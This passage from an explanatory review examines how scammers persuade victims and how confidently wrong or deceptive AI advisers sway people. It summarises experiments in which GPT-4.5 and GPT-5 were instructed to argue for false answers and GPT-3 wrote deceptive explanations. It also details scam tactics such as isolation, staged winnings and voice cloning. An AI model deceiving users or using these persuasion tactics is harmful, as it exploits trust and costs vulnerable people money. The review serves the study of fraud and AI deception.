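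The investigator then told her to tell nobody, not even her husband, because anyone close to her might be a suspect. This cut her off from the people most likely to recognise the scam, and made silence seem like a way to protect her family. The callers also kept her on the phone for hours, which left her little chance to consult anyone else.

The callers began with **small requests**, asking her to confirm information, listen, stay on the line and say how much money she had. Each request was reasonable if the previous claim was true. A third caller, supposedly from the CIA, added **urgency** by saying her accounts were about to be frozen and she needed to withdraw enough cash to live on. When she wanted proof, she received a call that displayed the FTC's real number. She handed the cash to a driver that evening.

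She saw no staged winnings, because she was trying to prevent a loss rather than make a profit. Sunk costs probably mattered less, since she made only one payment.

### Twenty-eight days of romance-baiting

A romance-baiting scammer has more time. *Victim as a Service* follows a 28-day conversation between a real scammer and an LLM playing "Jason", a 53-year-old software engineer.

On the first day, the scammer praised Jason's posts on the social network Truth Social. Within a few messages she had introduced herself as a Ukrainian beautician, sent a selfie, and asked about his age, job and routine. On day 5, in the twelfth message, she made her first small request by suggesting they move to WhatsApp or Telegram.

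For the next five days she sent morning greetings, photographs, and news of her meals and exercise. She asked Jason for a picture, and he sent one. When he said he tried to be in bed by 23:00, she replied that she went to bed at around 23:30, a small similarity of the kind that makes people like each other. Then she sent a link to *Bitcoin Magazine* and asked whether he had heard of bitcoin. She drew authority from expertise rather than an official position, mentioning a family member's knowledge of investing and offering to teach Jason herself.

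From day 10 she asked Jason about his account at Coinbase, a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, and he told her it held a little over $300. On day 12, after checking which phone he had, she pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store. By then he had changed messaging services, sent a photograph and revealed his balance, none of which had cost him any money. There was hardly any urgency, and a deadline might have made her seem less like a friend with time to spare. The researchers note that scammers often avoid asking for money and instead get the victim to ask to invest. Victims who think investing was their own idea have more reason to follow through.

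Jason never installed the app, so the conversation can't show what happens after a payment. Al Levine, the retired sportswriter, did pay. The fake trading site showed him profits, which were his **staged winnings**, and he sent more money soon after the first one appeared. The site later demanded a tax of about 17% of the balance it displayed, which would have looked like a bargain to anyone who believed the balance. Refusing would have meant giving up everything already invested, which is how **sunk costs** keep people paying.

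He also misled his financial adviser about what the money was for. The Office of Fair Trading found that many victims keep quiet without being told to. The researchers suspected that these victims partly knew the decision was unwise and feared hearing someone else confirm it.

### Whitty's model and its exceptions

*The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) divides romance fraud into seven stages, while *Tainted Love* reports five. The extra stages are the victim's hope of finding an ideal partner, further requests after the first payment, and a later fraud by the same criminal or a new one, but there is no separate stage for the revelation. Whitty based the model on interviews with 20 people, 16 of whom had lost between £300 and £240,000.

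In these stories, every woman's supposed partner held a position of authority, such as army general or successful businessman, and supposed diplomats, lawyers and doctors often joined in. One woman, Elaine, paid £3,000 because a "diplomat" told her that the date stamp on her partner's parcel had expired. Whitty also draws on the near win, an idea from gambling research. A victim buys the plane ticket, prepares for the meeting, and then learns of an accident on the way to the airport. The meeting seems to have come so close to happening that another payment looks worthwhile.

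Most of the scammers started with a gift or a small sum, but "Fiona" gave more than £90,000 in a single weekend after about a month of grooming with no earlier requests. Others asked for a large sum and then settled for less. When "Fred" said he could not afford £2,000 for an air fare, the scammer agreed to accept half. Cialdini and colleagues had shown how well this tactic can work in an experiment in Arizona. Only 17% of passers-by agreed to chaperone young offenders on a trip to the zoo, but 50% agreed if the researchers had first asked them to volunteer as weekly counsellors for two years.

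Grooming may matter more than the size of the first step. One man recognised a scammer who asked for money after two weeks but trusted another who waited over a year. Whitty's interviews can't show which matters more, because everyone she interviewed had been deceived at least for a time. People who ignored the same approaches might have described the same techniques.

### Do victims stop thinking?

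A popular explanation is that scams push people into quick, shallow judgement. It comes from dual-process theories, which distinguish weighing a message carefully from relying on shortcuts such as an attractive source or an official logo. Fraud researchers most often use two of these theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. On this view, a deadline leaves no time for careful thought, while fear or desire draws attention to the reward and away from the warning signs.

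Norris, Brookes and Dowell (2019) report in *The Psychology of Internet Fraud Victimisation* that fraudulent emails with a deadline drew more responses in a study of 321 students. Another study found that relying on mental shortcuts doubled the likelihood of falling for phishing by email or on Facebook.

The broader evidence for the elaboration likelihood model is weaker than its popularity suggests. Norris and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found mixed support for it. They also point out that one of the field's most cited papers, by Langenderfer and Shimp, relies largely on anecdotal evidence. That paper argues that strong motivation makes people miss warning signs when a message arouses desire but helps them spot the signs when it doesn't. Researchers could fit almost any result to this claim unless they measured motivation and desire separately.

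*Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* (2023), a later review of 17 studies, says the link between quick judgement and online fraud needs more verification. Fourteen of the studies came from the United States. The measurements came from simulations, which may differ from real fraud, and researchers using the elaboration likelihood model generally measured attention and elaboration rather than the two routes to persuasion that the model proposes.

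Long scams fit the theory worst. The victims Whitty studied asked for boarding passes and checked the news from the country where their partner claimed to be. When one wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, the scammer quickly made up a story about a Nigerian ambassador. Whitty thinks a better explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people explain away facts that conflict with something they badly want to believe. In the Exeter questionnaires, too, victims reported making more mental effort than non-victims. This suggests that effort offers little protection when the scammer supplies the evidence. It doesn't show that thinking hard makes people more likely to be scammed, since many non-victims had probably thrown the letter away unread.

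Quick judgement is a reasonable explanation for clicking on a phishing email, and perhaps for some of a victim's compliance during a frightening phone call. It does much less to explain why a victim keeps paying for weeks. More time to think helps mainly if the victim uses it to get information that the scammer doesn't control.

### Can people hear a cloned voice?

AI can copy a familiar voice, and people often don't notice. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and artificial speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

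Later work on cloned voices found larger errors. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used 40 artificial and 40 human voices. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices.

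Those last two figures mean that listeners called 42% of clones artificial, but also 38% of real voices. If one call in a hundred used a clone, then in 10,000 calls these listeners would correctly suspect 42 clones and wrongly suspect 3,762 real people, so only about 1% of their suspicions would be right. On these numbers, a listener's feeling that a voice sounds fake or real is almost useless for telling whether it is a clone.

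Deepfakes in other media are no easier to detect. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of about 56%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was about 57% for video and 53% for images.

These experiments may well understate how often people fall for fake voices. Participants knew that some of the material was fake, whereas truth-default theory predicts that somebody who answers a call from what sounds like a crying grandchild won't consider that it might be fake. Voice software has also improved since. But most participants heard short recordings of strangers. A parent knows a child's voice far better and can ask questions, so the error rates don't directly predict what share of families would pay.

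### Cues that AI makes cheap

AI helps scammers most by improving the cues they already used. In the study of 321 students, poor grammar and similar signs of deception drew attention and reduced responses. An LLM removes those signs at almost no cost.

| Cue | Does AI make it cheap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent language | Yes | An LLM writes well in many languages and can keep one character's style for weeks |
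| Familiar voice | Yes | Cloning software can work from a recording of the speaker |
| Expert vocabulary | Yes | An LLM can talk like a lawyer or a trader and answer follow-up questions |
| Official-looking documents | Yes | Software can produce them to order, though Whitty's scammers managed without it |
| Private personal details | Partly | Software can search public posts, but an account number must come from a leak, a theft or the victim |
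| A verified channel | No | A call to the number on a bank card goes to the bank, whoever made the first call |
| A real record | No | A forged licence does not create an entry in the regulator's own register |

A verified channel is one that the victim chooses independently. The number on Cowles's screen did not qualify, because callers can fake a displayed number, as they could long before voice cloning. A scammer can also borrow the name of a genuine firm, so finding the firm in a register proves only that it exists.

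Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore how confident or friendly someone seems and to compare what they say with what is known about the situation. He was writing about human liars, many of whom seem honest, but the advice suits AI even better because software can now imitate almost any manner. An imitation of a grandson's voice, however accurate, does not make it true that he is in jail.

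An assistant that misinforms its own user has the fluent language and expert vocabulary of these scams but usually lacks their other tactics, such as deadlines, requests for secrecy and imaginary profits. The user can also check the answer elsewhere. Truth-default theory still applies, because people who ask a question generally expect a true answer. The research on authority and belief is therefore relevant to ordinary assistants, while the research on sunk costs and escalating requests applies only if a system is designed to make such requests or learns to make them.

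## Does sounding certain make a deceiver more believable?

Sounding certain usually makes a deceiver somewhat more believable, mainly when the listener has no easy way to check. The average effect was small in the largest direct test, and it can reverse once listeners catch the source in a mistake. Even a small effect is useful to a scammer, because sounding certain is free and requires no forged letter, cloned voice or leaked account number.

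### Why people trust certainty

In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen used game theory to propose the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating a source's expressed certainty as evidence of its knowledge. They assumed that speakers sound as sure as their information makes them feel and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. From these assumptions, they proved that two people who want the same outcome but have different information can reliably reach the best joint decision by talking it over.

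*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better, and the other knows nothing about either option. The friend who knows nothing does best to go along with the one who sounds sure, even without hearing her reasons. The paper's proof of this doesn't cover people whose interests conflict, such as a customer and a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years. The dealer knows more about the car than the customer does, but wants the sale whether or not the car will last.

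When interests match, the habit works well. Pulford and colleagues gave each student in a pair a target shape and asked which of two other shapes was closer to it in size. One student's target made the answer fairly obvious, while the other's was midway between the two. Each student earned 40p if both chose correctly, 20p if both made the same wrong choice, and nothing if they disagreed. The pair settled on the better-informed student's answer in 86% of trials and on the other student's in 8%.

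Another experiment compared pairs who talked face to face with pairs who typed messages from separate rooms, and found no significant difference in who persuaded whom. People can evidently convey certainty in text alone, as a scammer on WhatsApp has to. The better-informed students often conveyed it just by suggesting an answer first, which happened in 73% of trials. But the experimenters varied what people knew rather than how they sounded, so the results can't show how much of the persuasion came from tone.

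Certainty can be a good clue to accuracy outside the laboratory too. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, if the police test them properly.

But even sincere speakers can sound surer than they should. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. A salesperson may therefore believe their own exaggerated pitch, which makes certainty a weaker clue to accuracy even when nobody is lying.

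### What a deceiver gains from sounding certain

An invented example shows how much a listener should learn from a certain tone. Suppose that honest advisers get half of a set of hard questions right. They sound certain in 80% of their correct answers and 20% of their wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are certain and correct, and 10 are certain and wrong. A listener who hears a certain answer should therefore raise their estimate that it is correct from 50% to 80%:

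chance that a certain answer is correct = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Suppose a deceiver is also right half the time but sounds certain every time. All 100 answers sound certain and 50 are correct, so the tone carries no information and the listener should stay at 50%. But a listener who mistakes the deceiver for an honest adviser will still move to 80%, which is 30 percentage points higher than the deceiver's accuracy justifies. The listener's error is larger when a scammer asks for money, because the claim that matters is then false.

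A certain tone can still be useful evidence when some advisers lie. Suppose that one adviser in ten always lies and always sounds certain, while the other nine are honest. Of 1,000 answers, 360 are certain and correct, 90 are certain but honestly mistaken, and 100 are lies that sound certain. A certain answer is then correct about 65% of the time, compared with 45% for all answers. Honest advisers are right in 80% of their certain answers, so a listener who expects that accuracy from every certain answer will trust too much.

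Overconfidence among honest advisers has a similar effect. If they sounded confident in half of their wrong answers instead of a fifth, a confident answer would be correct only 62% of the time, even with no liars.

### What happens when a confident source is wrong

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

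In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), a moderate and an overconfident adviser predicted the same direction for every stock and were both right in 18 of 24 cases, but the overconfident adviser stated 15 percentage points more confidence. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other said 80%. In the third experiment, the extra confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought an adviser had made.

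Under the calibration hypothesis of Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, the overconfident adviser should have lost credibility with these students, because they could see how the stocks had performed. The hypothesis is that people at first assume a source's confidence matches its accuracy, then revise that assumption when they get evidence about it. A confident source should therefore lose more credibility from a mistake than a hesitant one.

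The evidence comes from studies of imaginary witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had college students judge testimony about a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's account, students at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one, but this reversed after they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In a follow-up with two opposing witnesses, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

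The example of the invented advisers shows why this reaction makes sense. If a listener knows that one adviser in ten is a liar and catches an adviser in a confident falsehood, the chance that this adviser is a liar rises from 10% to about 53%. This is because honest advisers state confident falsehoods in only 10% of their answers, while liars do so in all of them. A hesitant mistake would show that the adviser is honest, because the liars in the example never hesitate.

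*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged five and six judged how credible informants were. Both age groups considered the informants' confidence and accuracy, but only the adults considered how well the two matched.

### When checking costs something

Sah and colleagues reconciled the two sets of results by varying how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Their participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could revise their guesses after seeing a fictional adviser's estimate. Accurate guesses earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and the unconfident ones about 30%. In the relevant trials, some advisers in each group were always right and others were always wrong.

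When participants learned the truth after each photograph, sounding confident made inaccurate advisers less credible. In the first study, with 184 people, advisers who were always wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23 out of 5 if they sounded confident and 2.84 if they did not. Accurate advisers still gained a little from sounding confident (4.00 against 3.67).

The second study had 377 participants. Some got feedback free after every photograph, some never got it, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn on a photograph. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the estimate completely).

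| Feedback on the adviser | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not the advice was right. But they rated these advisers' credibility at only 3.54 out of 5 on average, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed most of the effect.

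When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Whether the adviser was right had no effect on how often they bought it. Sounding confident can therefore help a deceiver in two ways: listeners give the claim more weight and are less likely to check it. People who never bought feedback moved about twice as far towards a confident adviser (0.83) as towards an unconfident one (0.42), whereas buyers moved equally far towards both. But people chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

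Feedback didn't make people ignore bad advice either. In the free-feedback group, participants whose adviser was wrong every time still moved about halfway towards the adviser's estimates on average. Giving the advice some weight was reasonable if participants in this second study believed what the experimenters had told those in the first, that the adviser had seen a full-body picture of each person. Scam victims similarly give weight to what a "bank investigator" tells them when the caller seems to have access to their account.

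Price and Stone's students oddly preferred the overconfident adviser despite seeing the results. Sah and colleagues suggest that the students had little reason to pay attention, since they made no predictions themselves and apparently had no money at stake. The 15-point gap between the advisers may also have been too small to look like overconfidence. And whenever both advisers were right, the overconfident one looked closer to the truth, because 80% is nearer than 65% to something that happened. The first two explanations would also apply to many casual listeners, who hear a slightly overconfident claim and have little reason to track the speaker's accuracy.

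Scammers often make it hard for victims to check their claims, as Charlotte Cowles's callers did by cutting her off from her family. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that a confident manner would also have made her less inclined to seek a second opinion, though they didn't test anything as frightening as her situation.

### How large is the effect?

The best single estimate comes from a preregistered replication, with 1,018 participants, of an experiment on restaurant recommendations by Karmarkar and Tormala. They had reported in 2010 that sounding certain makes non-experts more persuasive but experts less so. The replication did not support that pattern. Expressing certainty increased persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.36.

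That effect is small. Someone who read a recommendation that sounded certain would be more persuaded than someone who read an uncertain one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate was 0.28 for experts and 0.10 for non-experts, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a scammer who poses as an expert has little reason to fear that sounding certain will backfire.

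The effect in Sah and colleagues' no-feedback group looks much larger, probably because people had little information except a face and a number. The confident and unconfident advisers also differed in confidence by 65 percentage points, more than most real advisers would.

Other experiments found that admitting uncertainty can make people more likely to follow advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. Participants then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the forecast over their own prediction when the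 forecast included a range. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies.

This result conflicts with the confidence heuristic less than it first appears to. An adviser who gives a precise range sounds competent rather than hesitant, and someone whose own guess falls outside the range has a new reason to doubt that guess. When participants saw only the best guess, no one claimed to be certain of it. The result does count against the idea that people simply dislike uncertainty, which matters for AI systems that state doubt. A deceiver could also invent a range to be more persuasive, because the range increased how much participants followed the advice, whether it was good or bad.

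Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that the heuristic can reverse for some people when they judge forecasts about investments, products and sports. People who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert.

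The reversal disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain, so reflective people may still be vulnerable to some confident deceivers. Nobody can be sure what bitcoin will do next month, so a reflective person has good reason to distrust someone who claims to be. But a real bank employee could be sure that a payment had left an account, so a scammer who makes that kind of claim may sound completely certain without arousing the same suspicion. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A careful deceiver could imitate this by admitting doubt about unimportant things.

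The evidence on who is likely to respond this way is also mixed. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard tended to prefer the overconfident adviser more. The two findings can both be right, because enjoying thought is different from being able to spot a trick question. But together they make it risky to predict who will resist a confident scammer from how thoughtful someone seems in general.

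### When the speaker profits from a lie

Most of these experiments used fictional advisers with nothing to gain. In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) came closer to a scam by giving real people a reason to mislead each other. The researchers used the shape task again, with 55 pairs of students, but changed the payments. If both students chose correctly, each stood to win £30. If only one did, that student stood to win £60 and the other £10 or nothing. The researchers paid only two students, chosen by lottery.

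The better-informed students opened with the right answer in 63% of trials, waited for their partner to suggest something in 31%, and opened with a lie in only 6%. When they opened with a lie and stuck to it, their partners chose the wrong shape 81% of the time. In an earlier pilot study, people who worked alone with equally unhelpful drawings chose wrongly only about half the time. Sustained lies were therefore effective, although there were fewer than 50 of them.

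The partners also lost money by rejecting about 20% of the honest first suggestions. They accepted the other 80%, even though they knew the speaker could profit from misleading them. When the same researchers had paid pairs to cooperate, the better-informed student's answer prevailed in 86% of trials. The comparison is rough because the students and payments were different, but a conflict of interest seems to have made people only a little more suspicious. Under Thomas and McFadyen's theory, people had no reason to trust a confident speaker in that situation, but many did.

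Students in this game could win £60 if their partner merely ignored the right answer, so hiding their own confidence was often enough. A scammer, by contrast, needs the victim to accept a false story and act on it, and so has more reason to feign confidence than to hide it. The researchers also did not control how certain the liars sounded, so they could not tell whether certainty made the lies more effective.

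None of these experiments involved actual fraud, so they can't show how much more money scammers take when they sound certain. Participants were typically students or online volunteers who risked a small prize on a judgement that took a minute or two. In Sah and colleagues' studies, 92% of participants were between 18 and 35, whereas people over 60 report the largest losses to scams. Scammers also combine certainty with affection, fear or official titles, and no one has separated the effect of certainty from the effects of these other tactics. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people respond the same way to wrong answers from an AI assistant.

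Fake investments differ from the laboratory in another way that probably favours the deceiver. Sah and colleagues' participants received true feedback or none, while Al Levine saw invented profits on the fake trading site that made "Daisy" look both confident and right. In the experiments, advisers who were both earned the highest credibility ratings, at 4.41 out of 5 when feedback was free in the second study. Even a listener who judged advisers by their results would have trusted Daisy more after seeing those profits.

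## Do people notice when an AI assistant is confidently wrong?

People reject some of an AI assistant's false claims, but in experiments they kept following the assistant just as often unless someone showed them the correct answers. The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments. The researchers controlled how accurate the AI advisers were and made some of them wrong every time.

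### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). The researchers wanted hard questions, and the 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

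Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Participants who got feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

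| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Switched to an AI that had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

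Feedback made a difference to the 123 students in the first experiment, but 61% still switched to the answer given by an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. The students had been only 21% confident in their original answers on average, but 61% is still significantly higher than the roughly 40% the researchers estimate would switch by chance at that level of confidence. On a two-choice question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can pick the other answer, but most of these students did not do so.

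The second experiment removed the feedback, and the adviser's record then made almost no difference. Among the 128 students, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% and the always-right adviser 90%.

These two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in some other way. The third experiment ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one that the student had answered correctly and felt surest about, with an average confidence of 95%. Every adviser therefore had to argue for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser that had been right until then, and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the first adviser and 48% to the second, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.35).

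The 67% is therefore the rate at which people with good information about an adviser let it talk them out of a correct belief. They had a sensible reason to do so, because in two of the earlier conversations they had been confidently wrong and the adviser had corrected them. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but it made them easier to mislead when the adviser had been honest until the last question. A fake trading site that pays out a small first withdrawal builds the same kind of good record.

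Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Hints persuaded 17% of people, and conversations persuaded 42%. With feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%). People may have learned how reliable the advice was without forming any bond with the adviser, as they would with a weather forecast. But five short chats about physics are a weak test of bonding and a poor guide to the weeks of grooming in a romance scam.

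### Doubting the claim but not the source

Students who got no feedback evidently noticed something wrong with many of the adviser's false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. But those who had heard only false arguments were no more resistant in the fifth conversation than those who had heard only true ones.

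Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Students' ratings at the end of the second experiment fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser was wrong, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one only 4.0, the same as the one that was right half the time.

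People also sometimes followed an adviser they doubted. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Jean Booth showed the same gap when she paid a soldier she half disbelieved.

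People also had trouble telling a mistake from a lie. Those who knew that the adviser had been wrong every time thought it was about equally likely to have made errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). This matters because an assistant that is bad at physics may still be good at recipes, but people should not keep using one that has been instructed to mislead them.

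### When does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not affect the comparison. The AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Nearly all of the truth's advantage came from people who already felt sure of their answer. The truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive for people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point for people who were 50% confident. With one-line hints, the truth had no advantage, so people seem to have needed to hear the argument before they could find fault with it.

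This protects people on few questions. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so they were both confident and correct on about one question in nine. The share may be even lower outside the laboratory, because people tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know.

Some of the advantage may also come from GPT-4.5 sometimes conceding when it could not defend a false position. One question asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled every day and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. When the researchers excluded all conversations with concessions, the overall advantage for truth narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence remained. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment,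 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded on some of the questions they kept.

### AI advisers against human ones

The fourth experiment recruited 386 adults online, with an average age of 37. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who had the same instructions as GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback.

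People ended up choosing the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

A good record helped only the AI. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person. Or the human advisers may have gained little trust from being right because they explained their answers badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements (such as that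 Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Knowing this did not make them immune to persuasion. The human advisers were volunteers with no training in persuasion, and in 48% of their conversations they had to argue against their own original answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an AI would do better than a professional fraudster.

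The study also leaves open whether trust in an AI grows with use. In the first conversation, the AI advisers overall persuaded 83% of the people they disagreed with. In the last, the always-right AI persuaded 90%, which is not a significant rise. That comparison is slightly unfair because, by design, advisers argued for the truth in about three quarters of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. A fairer but unplanned comparison shows a rise from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). In both comparisons, most of the AI's influence was already present in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

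### Longer answers and better excuses

Part of that influence comes from how an answer looks on the page. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three LLMs and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see.

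The models' internal confidence contained some useful information about which answers might be wrong that did not reach people who read the models' ordinary explanations. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

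People also overestimated how often the models were right, but this is weaker evidence of a problem than their poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to better answers would naturally guess too high.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers that varied in length and expressed certainty. They trusted answers most when the model wrote that it was "sure", less when it was "somewhat sure", and least when it was "not sure", so the confidence heuristic also applies to text from an AI. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. People trusted the long explanations more but were no better at telling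 which answers were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses, and the researchers found moderate evidence that length had no real effect on these scores.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. On these, people judged the AI's accuracy better, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They could tell when to doubt the AI but didn't know what to believe instead, and doubt only helps users who have a better source to check. When people overruled the AI on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

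*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early LLM. In both groups, the feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

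A deceptive AI label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The AI therefore reduced belief in true headlines more than it increased belief in false ones. If that holds for other kinds of claim, this deception would help a scammer who needs a victim to dismiss a genuine warning from a bank.

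Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The difference may be due to people's starting views rather than to lies being better arguments. Someone who already leans towards the right answer can move only a little further when an honest explanation confirms it, but can move much further the other way when a deceptive one contradicts it.

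People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. An explanation is valid if the headline's true-or-false label would have to be right whenever the explanation is true. For an invented headline saying that a town has banned bicycles, "This is true because the town has banned everything with wheels" would be valid, but "This is true because cyclists ride too fast" would not.

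The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could help, and it probably would against careless deceivers. But a valid argument can start from an invented fact, as the one about wheels does. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers that had to defend a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations. Today's models also reason far better than GPT-3, so they should leave fewer logical gaps for a trained reader to find.

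### Flattery and other tactics

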